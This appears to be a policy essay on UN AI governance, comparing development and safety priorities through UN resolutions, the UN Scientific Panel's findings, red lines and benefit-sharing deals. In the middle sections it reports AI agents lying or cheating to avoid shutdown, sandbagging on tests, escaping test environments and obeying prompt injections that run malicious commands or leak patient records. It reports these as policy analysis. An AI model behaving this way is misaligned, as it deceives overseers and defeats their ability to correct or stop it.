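António Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. The phrase is polite but hardly an endorsement. Guterres also praised China's open models and asked for common standards on testing, risk identification and liability.

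WAICO's members could learn more about its purpose by asking it to pay for something that does not help sell Chinese products. A set of medical test questions in Kiswahili, free for anyone to use, would be a good choice. It would be a public good in the economic sense, and health ministries could use it to find faults in any supplier's model, including a Chinese one.

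## Which risks the development texts name and which they omit

The English word "safe" is nearly as broad as *anquan*. In UN and summit texts it can describe a product that works reliably, a service that respects people's rights and does not harm children, a computer system that resists hackers, a model that will not help criminals, or a highly capable system that people can still correct and stop. The development texts cover most of these meanings to some degree but usually leave out the last.

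### Five meanings of "safe"

If a health ministry buys an AI agent to answer patients' questions and book their appointments, officials will probably worry first about wrong answers. The United Nations panel explains that a language model learns to turn one fluent sentence into many others, but far more of these changes keep the sentence fluent than keep it true. Replacing one person's name with another's, for example, leaves a sentence that reads just as well but may be false. Such mistakes matter because about a quarter of chatbot conversations reportedly concern health or wellness.

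The agent could also answer correctly and still harm patients, perhaps by exposing their records or by keeping a distressed teenager in conversation when she needs a doctor. The safety commitments in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, which UN members adopted in September 2024, focus mostly on harms of this kind. Governments promised an online space that protects users' "mental health and well-being", and they referred several times to the sexual exploitation of children.

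The agent reads whatever patients send, so an attacker could also hide an instruction in a message and get the agent to pass on other people's records. The panel cites tests in which hidden instructions made popular coding agents run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

A model can resist such attacks and still help its own user attack someone else. Firefox's developers fixed roughly 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025. In April 2026 they fixed 423, with advanced models helping to find them. A criminal could use the same models to look for the same flaws and exploit them.

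Loss of control can happen without a hacker or a malicious user. The ministry might tell its agent to stop messaging patients, and the agent might continue and hide that it was doing so. The earlier checks would not reveal this, because an agent that gives accurate answers, protects records and refuses criminal requests may still resist when someone tries to switch it off.

### The wording of the UN texts

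*Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265, March 2024), the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, defines such systems as "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", respectful of human rights and privacy, "sustainable development oriented" and responsible. Taken strictly, "explainable" would rule out today's frontier models, since their developers cannot fully explain how the models reach an answer. The definition includes development but does not mention people's ability to stop a system.

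The UN General Assembly then adopted China's resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), that July. The table compares the two resolutions and the Compact's objectives on safety, data and AI with the Bletchley Declaration, which governments wrote for a summit on the risks of frontier AI.

| Text | Catastrophic harm | Biological or chemical weapons | Loss of control | Testing before release | Duties on developers |
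|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, resolution 78/265 | Not named; nearest is "accidents and compound threats" | Not named | Not named; "human oversight" | Yes: "prior to the deployment and use" | "Encourages" companies to obey the law and UN human rights principles |
| UN General Assembly, resolution 78/311 | Not named; "potential risks and challenges" | Not named | Not named | No; "testing" appears only in a list of life-cycle stages | None on safety |
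| United Nations, Global Digital Compact | Not named | Not named | Not named; "robust human oversight" | No; "impact assessments" for human rights | "Auditable public reports"; "human rights due diligence" |
| Bletchley Declaration | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Weapons not named; "biotechnology" | "Unintended issues of control" | "Safety testing", with no stage specified | "Particularly strong responsibility" for frontier developers |

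In resolution 78/265, the Assembly encouraged testing during design and before deployment. This is more specific about timing than the Bletchley Declaration, so the column on testing does not fit a simple contrast between development and safety. But the Assembly asked for measures "that promote innovation" and did not say which risks they should cover. A company could do what the paragraph describes by checking its loan software for bias against women or by checking whether a frontier model would help with weapons.

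"Human oversight" in resolution 78/265 is weaker than it may sound. The resolution's examples are the review of automated decisions and "effective redress" for people they affect. If software wrongly stops someone's pension, an official should be able to review the case and restore the pension. This protection is valuable, but it assumes that the official can overrule the software, which is not true when humans have lost control of it.

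The two resolutions also share most of a sentence, which warns about "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use" of AI without adequate safeguards. The March text then lists the harms: discrimination, damage to privacy and reliable information, accidents, and threats from malicious actors. The July text replaces this list with "could pose potential risks and challenges". It also adds a concern that breaches of international law could hinder AI's development, which is a risk to AI rather than one AI poses.

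Even the longer list in the March resolution begins with "risks that could hinder progress" towards the Sustainable Development Goals, so it presents harm first of all as an obstacle to development. A grid attack or an epidemic would fit this description, since either would set a country back by years, but so would a badly designed benefits system. The wording gives governments no basis for deciding which to prepare for first.

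China's own plans have different purposes. China wrote the 2024 action plan to carry resolution 78/311 further, according to the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All* (2024). Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented its five visions and ten actions as a response to the "widespread expectations of the Global South", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) has a wider scope. Its opening refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges" without specifying any, and one of the thirteen points that follow calls for a system of risk testing and evaluation. The plan's goal of controllability is presumably the broad *kekong*, so it should not be read as anticipating Xi's 2026 remark about loss of control.

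The omission of a risk from a resolution does not prove that its sponsors are indifferent to it. Eight months after signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm, China sponsored a resolution that contains no such warning because it addressed a different subject. The American representative who introduced resolution 78/265 referred to the "existential challenges" of AI, according to the United Nations record of the meeting, although the phrase does not appear in the resolution. Both resolutions exclude military AI, which explains some of their silence on weapons, but that exclusion does not cover a terrorist seeking a pathogen.

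The omissions still make it harder to justify funding for safety testing. Resolution 78/311 covers training courses, laboratories and technology transfer, but a capacity-building official working from it would find no paragraph that specifically supports funding a team to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. She could cite the aim of "minimizing its risks", but a colleague could cite the same aim to seek that money for a chatbot course that teaches people about risks.

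### The Panel's findings on control

In July 2026 the UN's Scientific Panel addressed control directly, reporting that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. Nobody can yet calculate how an agent will behave in the way an engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear. Developers train agents on examples and then test them on a limited number of cases. Agents may usually follow instructions, but the main evidence that they will do so in untested cases is their good behaviour in the tested ones.

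The Panel added that in laboratory settings AI systems had violated safety instructions, lied and cheated to avoid being shut down. Researchers usually study this by giving a model a task, giving it signs that it will soon be shut down, and observing what it does. These experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but their artificial conditions make them a poor guide to how often it would happen in a clinic or a bank.

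Another problem is that models may distort the results of pre-release tests. The Panel reported that leading models are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either on a person's instructions or on its own. If a model fails to design a pathogen in a test, the examiner cannot be sure whether it was unable to or held back. Governments that adopted the testing paragraph in resolution 78/265 in March 2024 probably assumed that tests would measure what they were meant to measure.

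The Panel was similarly doubtful about human oversight as a remedy. It found that nobody has made oversight a measurable requirement, with clear expectations about when a person must step in and whether they can reverse an agent's actions. Putting a reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. The Compact therefore commits governments to "robust human oversight" when no one can yet check whether they provide it.

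Some of the Panel's citations are weaker than its conclusions. It supports the claim about lying to avoid shutdown with a 2024 survey of AI deception by Peter Park and colleagues. It supports the claim that methods of control remain underdeveloped with *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, which is too old to show what methods existed in 2026. The conclusions are still probably right. Later that July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, and no developer has presented a method that reliably prevents this. But the weak citations make the findings easier for a government to dispute than they should be.

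The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, covers much of the same ground but is limited to the risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them, whereas the Panel also had to assess AI's benefits for health, schools and farming. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems were not yet capable of causing a loss of control. This is compatible with the Panel's finding that nobody can guarantee that AI systems will obey instructions, because a system too weak to escape human control may still ignore an instruction. It is also easier to learn how to correct such systems while they are weak.

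Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The Panel found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise required, but called the actual extent of the risk "poorly understood".

Agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the Panel, and the Panel cites the earlier report at several points, including for its central idea, the "evidence dilemma". The dilemma is that policymakers need evidence before they make decisions with large consequences, but good evidence may come too late for those decisions to help.

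The dilemma comes partly from how slowly research moves. According to the UN transcript of the Panel's press briefing, Bengio said that studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two, during which the models keep improving. He considered several futures plausible, from a near-term plateau to rapid growth as AI systems do more to design their successors, and said that governments need decisions that hold up in all of them. His co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, added that policy can fail by waiting for evidence or by acting without it.

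The evidence dilemma applies to benefits as well as dangers. A ministry that waits for a full trial of its health agent may lose two years of better care, and by then the supplier will have replaced the model in the trial. The dilemma is a reason to decide before the evidence is complete, but it does not by itself favour caution. The Panel favours caution because it observes that some mistakes with AI are not reversible.

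### Criticism of the Panel

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned the Panel's independence in Tech Policy Press. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, pointed out that the Panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or any conditions. It has published no declarations of its members' interests. They stressed that these gaps are not evidence of anyone having captured the Panel, and asked for a standing committee on conflicts of interest and pooled funding that no single government could tie to a particular result.

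Tucker and colleagues also had doubts about the role of governments. UN members appointed the experts and set the calendar, and Tucker and colleagues could not tell whether states may filter what the Panel publishes. Some governments have tried to influence which subjects the Panel covers. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and that Ukraine saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert Russia had nominated. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that, during the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some guidance over the Panel and richer countries opposed it.

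Tucker and colleagues' most important criticism for the dispute over development and safety is that the Panel emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk, covers the harms of existing systems less thoroughly, and does not explain why. They noted that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members.

The report partly supports this charge. Only two of the eight headings in its main survey of evidence, on measuring capabilities and on agents, are mostly about advanced systems. The others cover concentrated power, neglected languages, the AI divide, the conditions for useful AI, disinformation and human rights. The executive summary lists sexual deepfakes and chatbot-related deaths before catastrophic outcomes. But the critics are right that the Panel does not explain how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether loss of control is prominent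 because of the evidence or because of who sits on the Panel.

Tucker and colleagues also objected to the way the Panel reports agreement. Its mandate covers scientific disagreements as well as consensus, but the report presents a broad consensus with a note that no member is expected to endorse every point. At the briefing on 1 July, Ressa had said that forty scientists who must agree "build toward the center", so the result is "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If so, the report resembles a UN resolution, since a risk that some members thought serious could have been left out because others did not.

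The critics published a week after Ressa's comments, so she was not answering them, and the Panel does not seem to have replied in public. Its report does state that members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Bengio argued that the Panel makes no recommendations because they would politicise its work and distort the science, and that states should settle policy in the Global Dialogue. He added that he and Ressa are active in policy debates outside the Panel. That is their right, but it strengthens the case for the declarations that Tucker and colleagues want.

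In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio makes a different complaint, that the Panel's definition of AI leaves people out. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", whereas the Panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention humans. He objects in particular to the statements that models lie to avoid shutdown and that chatbots "developed" sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. He argues that companies trained the chatbots in a way that strengthened this tendency, and that executives then released them.

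Salvaggio's point about responsibility is a good one and also applies to most texts in the table. A drafter who writes about risks that "AI poses" need not mention a company, and can then easily leave out what the company should do. His argument is less convincing as a reply to the findings on control, because an operator who cannot turn a model off has the same problem whether or not the model can intend anything, and would want to know about it before buying. The Panel also gives companies some attention, reporting that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

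### Red lines for uses and for capabilities

In AI governance, a red line is a limit that no one should cross whatever the benefits. People use the term for two kinds of rule. A government might ban a use of AI, such as mass surveillance or weapons that select and kill people without human control, or it might ban building systems with a certain capability, such as copying themselves without permission.

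Whether a rule bans a use or limits a capability affects who has to obey it and when. Face-recognition software can unlock a phone or track a dissident across a city. Under a ban on mass surveillance, the software stays legal, and the police break the rule only when they use it on the crowd. A developer could break a capability limit inside its own laboratory, before the system has any users. To enforce that limit, someone has to define a threshold and test for it, which is harder when models can recognise tests. A surveillance ban has a simpler and perhaps worse enforcement problem, because the government that should enforce it may be conducting the surveillance.

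The Global Call for AI Red Lines combined the two. Ressa announced it at the UN in September 2025, and Bengio was among the more than 200 prominent people who signed it. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with means of enforcing them, by the end of 2026. The organisers' examples of what to forbid included uses such as mass surveillance, autonomous killing and handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, as well as AI behaviour such as replicating without authorisation and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. They also proposed banning systems that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of them. If the Panel's account of shutdown experiments is right, developers would struggle to prove that their current agents could be shut down this way.

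At the Global Dialogue, Guterres listed safety and red lines as separate priorities among his four. The limit on AI use he has sought most persistently is a ban on lethal weapons that operate without human control, which he asked states in 2023 to adopt by 2026. UN members limited the Dialogue and the Panel to "the non-military domain" when they created them, so autonomous weapons belong in separate talks.

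The Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil society groups, also wants agreed definitions of red lines, but it starts from human rights. Its submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), describes red lines as "applications and practices" that are unacceptable because of their risks to human rights, democracy and people's well-being. The Alliance also asks for a shared understanding of how to impose moratoria on systems that pose unacceptable risks, and warns of "ethics dumping", in which companies try out experimental AI in countries that have no rules against it. It wants the Dialogue to move beyond a "narrow focus" on AI safety and deal with harms that people in the Global South already suffer, such as exploitation in data work, instead of "hypothetical future risks".

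UN members have already accepted something close to the Alliance's kind of red line. In resolution 78/265, the General Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. This is about the strongest wording in the resolution, but it names no system and leaves each government to judge its own systems. Limits on capabilities exist mainly inside companies. The United Nations panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that pass certain risk thresholds, but the developers choose those thresholds and no outsider verifies them.

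The Alliance's submission also makes it harder to interpret the results of the consultation before the Dialogue, in which most groups other than governments put safety first. Organisations could choose up to four priorities from a list, and the Alliance chose "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" but not capacity-building. It explained that trustworthiness must include democratic oversight and public accountability as well as technical robustness. Its answer would count as support for safety, as would that of a laboratory worried about agents that resist shutdown, although the two might disagree about almost everything the Dialogue should do next.

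## Should development come before safety?

A government that wants both development and safety still has to choose between them when it can send only one AI specialist abroad, or when a useful model is ready before testing is finished. People who rank development first usually say that exclusion from AI already does more harm, or that safety measures protect the countries in the lead, while those who rank safety first say that nobody could undo a catastrophe.

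### The case for putting development first

The South Centre, a research organisation whose members are developing countries, describes AI as "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). That statement and its longer *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) contain most of the following argument, though neither document directly compares exclusion with loss of control.

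1. Exclusion from AI does more harm today than loss of control does.
2. Diplomats and officials have too little time to deal fully with both.
3. A state without frontier developers can do little to prevent loss of control.
4. So such a state should put development first, and so should UN meetings, where most members are states of this kind.

Exclusion is probably the larger harm today, although nobody knows how large. Governments in the Global South are much more positive about AI's potential than those in the North, according to a brief listed on the South Centre's *AI Governance* page that examines speeches from the UN's high-level week in September 2026. In D+C's *Why the Global South can’t afford tech pessimism*, Payal Arora of Utrecht University likewise argues that AI offers huge opportunities there. But optimism about AI's benefits is weak evidence of how large its dangers are, and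 governments often prepare for harms that have not happened yet, as when a country buys vaccines before an epidemic while knowing that malaria kills more people that year.

Officials' time is scarce, and the South Centre notes that countries with limited resources struggle to take part in so many separate forums, whose outcomes often overlap. This is a good reason to merge meetings or send one regional delegation, but not a reason to discuss one topic over another. The South Centre itself still wants developing countries to help set safety approaches and evaluation frameworks, and it complains that global discussions play down AI's harms.

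*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) examines whether states without frontier developers can affect catastrophic risk. Malawi cannot inspect a training run in California, but it can vote at the UN, join its neighbours in setting conditions for suppliers, and prepare its banks for AI-assisted attacks.

Malawi's lack of influence over AI companies is also a poor reason to put development before safety, because its government cannot make a Californian company train its next model on better Chichewa data either. If joint pressure at the UN can help with that, as the South Centre hopes, it can also help with safety testing.

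The argument for putting development first is strongest when applied to a poor country's own budget. A health ministry that can afford either nurses or specialists in biological weapons should usually hire the nurses. The argument is weaker for the UN as a whole, because its members include the United States and China, which can do a great deal about the risk of losing control of AI.

### Safety rules, export controls and latecomers

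Another argument is that safety measures are barriers. Much of this argument appears in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report, and most contributors came from Chinese institutions and companies, including Alibaba and Tencent.

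1. Countries that lead in AI write the safety standards and tests, which makes it costlier for latecomers to comply.
2. Some leading countries also restrict exports of chips and technology.
3. These restrictions have not stopped AI from spreading.
4. So safety measures mainly preserve the leaders' advantage, and latecomers should resist them.

The World Internet Conference paper supports the first three claims but not the conclusion, because it calls safety the "foremost objective" of AI governance. Xi Jinping's complaint in Shanghai about "overstretching" national security comes closer to the conclusion.

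A safety rule applies to a product, so any developer whose model passes the test may sell it, whereas an export control applies to a buyer, who often has no test to pass. A Chinese data centre, for example, cannot qualify for a restricted chip by having excellent safeguards.

Badly written safety rules can still shut out latecomers. Suppose a start-up in Nairobi adapts a small model to advise farmers. Requiring every developer to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons might bankrupt the start-up, but the rule would cost it nothing if it applied only above a high threshold of capability. The start-up's customers might also benefit, because tests that a large developer pays for in California protect people in Kenya too.

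Export controls are a serious obstacle for China, but price is a larger one for most poor countries. Malawi, for example, still couldn't afford AI chips if the United States lifted its controls on China. The World Internet Conference paper reports that such equipment often costs African countries 10 to 30 times as much as it costs developed countries, relative to income per person.

The suspicion about motives has some basis. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on catastrophic risk, gives two reasons for limiting the spread of advanced AI. Reckless or hostile groups could cause pandemics or major cyberattacks, and foreign adversaries could erode the lead of US companies. Only the first reason is about safety for everyone. If a government would keep its controls even if the buyer accepted inspections, it is probably protecting an advantage.

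The claim that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading has little support. The World Internet Conference paper cites an article about a US export rule, but the article's title predicts damage to American leadership, which is a different claim. The paper also blames chip restrictions for holding countries back, which implies that the restrictions have some effect. Both points may be partly right, because a chip shortage can slow the training of new models without preventing anyone from copying finished ones.

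The paper also proposes its own controls. Governments would trace the final uses of AI, agree on rules for computing power and open-source algorithms, and be able to suspend hazardous research or restrict the spread of technology in an emergency. The paper's real objection is to one country imposing controls alone. That is a reasonable complaint about who decides, but it doesn't weaken the case for control.

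### The case for putting safety first

The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* summarises a proposed treaty under which governments would pause AI development once their safety institutes judged the risks, including loss of control, to be unacceptable. The treaty paper itself, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), notes that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. People who favour such measures commonly reason like this:

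1. Some AI catastrophes would be irreversible.
2. They would reach countries that had no part in causing them.
3. Benefits that arrive late are merely late.
4. So preventing catastrophe should come first when it conflicts with spreading benefits.

Irreversibility makes a catastrophe worse but not more likely. The precautionary principle in law addresses such cases. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers whether the principle creates a duty to regulate AI. It finds fairly strong support for the principle in international law, but no clear answer on whether the principle requires states to act or only justifies them if they do. A government could therefore use the principle more easily to defend its own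 pause than to force one on others.

The reach of a catastrophe would depend on its type. An engineered pandemic would cross borders, and a country with few hospitals would probably suffer badly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a joint international laboratory for the most advanced AI, predicts that developing states would suffer some of the greatest damage from dangerous systems. But a collapse of electronic trading in New York might barely affect a subsistence farmer. If poor countries had no part in causing the danger, that fact gives developers a reason to pay for prevention but gives poor countries no special duty to wait.

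The weakest premise in the case for delaying AI is that delay only postpones benefits, when it can also cause irreversible harm. A patient who goes blind because eye screening arrives a year too late will not get her sight back. Any decision to delay has to weigh such harm against the risk that the delay removes.

### What a delay costs, and who pays

Suppose a developer has a new model that would help clinics around the world but may also help someone start an epidemic. Holding it back for testing is worth the cost if

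Δp × L > b × T

Here Δp is how much the delay reduces the probability of catastrophe, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, b is the benefit the model would bring each year, and T is the length of the delay in years. All the numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose an AI model would save 100,000 lives a year, and testing it would delay its release by six months, so 50,000 people would die who could have been saved. Suppose also that the model could cause a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, and that testing it and fixing the problems found would lower the probability of this by 0.1 percentage points, perhaps from 0.3% to 0.2%. The delay would then prevent 0.001 × 100 million = 100,000 deaths on average, twice as many as it causes. The two numbers would be equal if the probability fell by 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000.

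Each of the other rows in this table changes one thing about that case.

| Case | Expected deaths averted | Lives lost by waiting | Worth the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 100,000 | 50,000 | Yes |
| A rival releases a similar model anyway, so the risk falls by only 0.01 points | 10,000 | 50,000 | No |
| Testing takes two years | 100,000 | 200,000 | No |
| Clinics meanwhile use an older model with 90% of the benefit | 100,000 | 5,000 | Yes |
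| The catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people | 8 million | 50,000 | Yes |

The delay achieves little if a rival releases a similar model, so people who want a pause also want a treaty. Using the older model is the easiest way to improve the result, because it gives most patients what they need while testers work on the new one.

Extinction changes the calculation most. With 8 billion lives at stake, a six-month delay saves more lives in expectation than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than one in 160,000. Nobody can estimate a probability that finely. Someone who thinks extinction is a realistic possibility will favour almost any delay that might help, while someone who thinks it impossible will give that row no weight. They disagree about the probability of extinction, which the formula takes as an input.

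The totals also don't show where the deaths occur. Suppose everyone who dies while waiting for the model lives in a poor country, and that poor countries would suffer 40% of the deaths in a catastrophe. With the original numbers, testing averts 40,000 deaths in poor countries, but the delay causes 50,000 there. In rich countries, testing averts 60,000 deaths and the delay causes none. Testing therefore saves a net 50,000 lives worldwide but results in a net loss of 10,000 in poor countries. If the danger is instead a disease that would cause 80% of its deaths in poor countries, testing averts 80,000 deaths there, so they also benefit from the delay.

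Rich countries could make up the difference. If ordinary health programmes can save a life for $5,000, then $50 million would save the missing 10,000 lives. That is less than 2% of the $3 billion that António Guterres wants for AI capacity. Those who ask for a delay can therefore often afford to compensate the people it harms, and a minister in a poor country has good reason to ask for the money before agreeing.

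The case for waiting also depends on who waits. A developer that holds back a model can lower the risk for the whole world, but a health ministry that refuses a model already on sale everywhere else barely lowers global risk, while its own patients go without the model's benefits. The ministry can therefore reasonably put development first while expecting the developer to put safety first. It should still check the model's medical advice, but it need not wait for a solution to the problem of loss of control.

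### Whether the two aims support each other

Diplomats often avoid the choice by saying that development and safety reinforce each other, as Sun Xiaobo did in Xi'an. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) supports this claim more fully than most. Its evidence comes from an index of responsible AI with data up to November 2023. Of the 41 African countries assessed, only 11 showed any activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. Only Kenya had evidence of government frameworks, government action and work outside government.

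They propose five remedies:

- Policy that starts from human rights and protects the people most exposed to AI's social and economic harms.
- An African AI Safety Institute to study risks and test models.
- Public education about AI.
- Early warning of deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
- A yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security.

The language tests are the best example of how development and safety can support each other, since a developer in Accra and a safety institute could share much of the work of collecting and checking Twi data. The yearly forum could also negotiate with technology companies over both fair terms and security on behalf of the whole continent.

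Scarce computing power makes it harder to pursue development and safety together. Segun and colleagues say that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and that this shortage makes it difficult for African groups to run complex evaluations of frontier models. More computers would help with both aims, but until they arrive, local developers cannot train models with the computing time that institutes use for evaluations.

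Development and safety fit together in this agenda partly because Segun and colleagues define the risks of AI broadly, including job losses, electronic waste and dependence on foreign companies. These are serious problems, and electronic waste already harms people who recycle it by hand. But if unemployment is a safety risk, then creating jobs is safety work, and the two aims agree by definition. The agenda offers much less on loss of control. Under that heading it deals mainly with autonomous weapons, stolen military technology and terrorists' use of AI, and it does not explain what an African institute would do about an AI agent that resists correction.

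The World Internet Conference paper describes safety, inclusiveness, clear responsibilities and long-term cooperation as "mutually reinforcing". It proposes asking leading developers to assess and manage the risks of frontier models, and protecting the right of affected countries to supervise them. For development, it suggests special bonds, shared financing and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets.

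The paper argues that a weak spot anywhere can endanger everyone because AI crosses borders easily. This gives rich countries a selfish reason to pay for regulators in poor ones, and is probably the best argument that development and safety help each other. The paper gives less guidance on what to do when they conflict. It calls for "controllable and secure" technology transfer, but doesn't specify who would decide that a model was too dangerous to transfer, or what a country would receive instead.

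Development and safety support each other better when a government is building institutions than when someone is deciding whether to release a particular model.

### Exchanging access for safety commitments

If a delay harms some countries more than others, governments can try to make a deal. They could base it on "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that all states share a duty, but those that did more to cause a problem, or can better afford to solve it, should do more. The principle comes from environmental law and appears in the Rio Declaration, as does the precautionary principle.

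In its submission *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, calls for making this principle a basic norm for AI, arguing that the digital economy has taken resources from the South and left it with most of the damage. According to Third World Network, the Global South Alliance supports the same principle, and both groups want worldwide commitments to fund locally led AI in developing countries.

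The Global Digital Justice Forum supports this principle but also wants strict safety rules. It rejects voluntary safety commitments and asks for binding standards, compulsory risk assessments before high-risk systems go into use, audits afterwards and a precautionary approach throughout. These requirements would be demanding for frontier developers wherever they are.

Climate policy shows how setting different duties for different countries can go wrong. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only a fixed list of industrialised countries had binding emissions targets. The United States never ratified it, and China, which had no target, became the largest emitter within about ten years. A fixed list would suit AI even less, because China calls itself a developing country but has some of the leading developers. Governments should instead base duties on what a developer's models can do. A small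 company in Lagos would then have light duties, and a frontier laboratory in Hangzhou would have the same heavy duties as one in San Francisco.

Benefit-sharing is a more direct deal. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, sharing access to finished systems and sharing the money they earn. Computing power and training methods would help a country build its own models, but could also spread dangerous capabilities. Access is easier to monitor but leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier. Money is the most flexible for the recipient but gives it little influence over the technology.

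Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk measures such as basic digital infrastructure. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly warns that the obstacles to benefiting from AI "run much deeper than access alone". The clinics in the worked example might be better compensated with electricity and nurses than with a discount on the next model.

Suppliers could make access to AI conditional on safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that a joint AI project might admit only states that join a governance regime. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. This combination offers something to both sides of the dispute, but it is hardest to apply when the technology a country wants is itself the dangerous capability.

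A supplier that can withhold access to AI over safety can also withhold it over how a country votes at the UN. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among five problems with benefit-sharing. The others are that markets may spread the benefits anyway, companies and states may refuse to share, sharing may increase risk, and rivalry between powers may limit sharing. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing*, benefit-sharing will most likely concentrate power further, given the dominance of the United States and China.

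These deals also tend to put conditions on the wrong countries. The safety commitments of the United States and China matter most, and neither country needs anyone's permission to use frontier AI. A poor country cannot promise to test a model it did not build, though it can usefully promise to prosecute misuse, report incidents and keep out data centres set up to avoid rules elsewhere.

Developing countries might do better to offer their markets and data in return for testing by the frontier powers. The South Centre argues, on grounds of fairness, that countries should treat AI training data as a sovereign resource. Control over that data would also give them something to bargain with.

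### The nuclear bargain

People who propose such exchanges often have the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in mind. Under the treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from others. The five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

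The treaty's record on the spread of weapons is better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its arsenal and joined the treaty in 1991. The treaty wasn't the only cause, because American protection also gave allies such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build weapons.

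The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has also had failures. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow, but none of the five recognised nuclear powers has disarmed. Inspectors could check whether weaker states kept their promises, but nobody could make the five powers keep their promise to pursue disarmament.

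At least one proposal for AI would repeat this mistake. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that would limit the computing power used for advanced AI, has an article in which states undertake to collaborate "in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to distribute the benefits, wording that closely resembles the nuclear powers' promise to disarm. The article sets no amount, date or penalty, so a developing country that accepted the limit would have no way to claim its share. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* goes a little further by building benefit-sharing into the consortium's governance, but countries would still join without access to the internal research.

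Nuclear material is also easier to control than AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and enriching it takes large facilities. A trained model is a file that someone can copy without the owner losing it. The chips used to train models are more like uranium, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. CFG's *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from a European research group, proposes building tamper-evident monitoring into these chips so that neutral inspectors could check training runs. The IAEA comparison works reasonably well for monitoring training, but much less well once training has finished.

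### Open-weight models as a test

Open-weight models are a hard test for all these deals, because they widen access more than any aid programme and their developers cannot recall them. Markets have already spread them widely. In a summary of the benefit-sharing report, Clare, Manning and Dennis say open models have been downloaded hundreds of millions of times, across more than 150 countries.

The South Centre favours open models as a way to avoid dependence on foreign companies. Segun and colleagues point out that African innovators can train such models on local data, which may make the models more accurate and less biased. They also warn that groups such as Boko Haram and al-Shabaab could use open tools for propaganda and to hide their identities.

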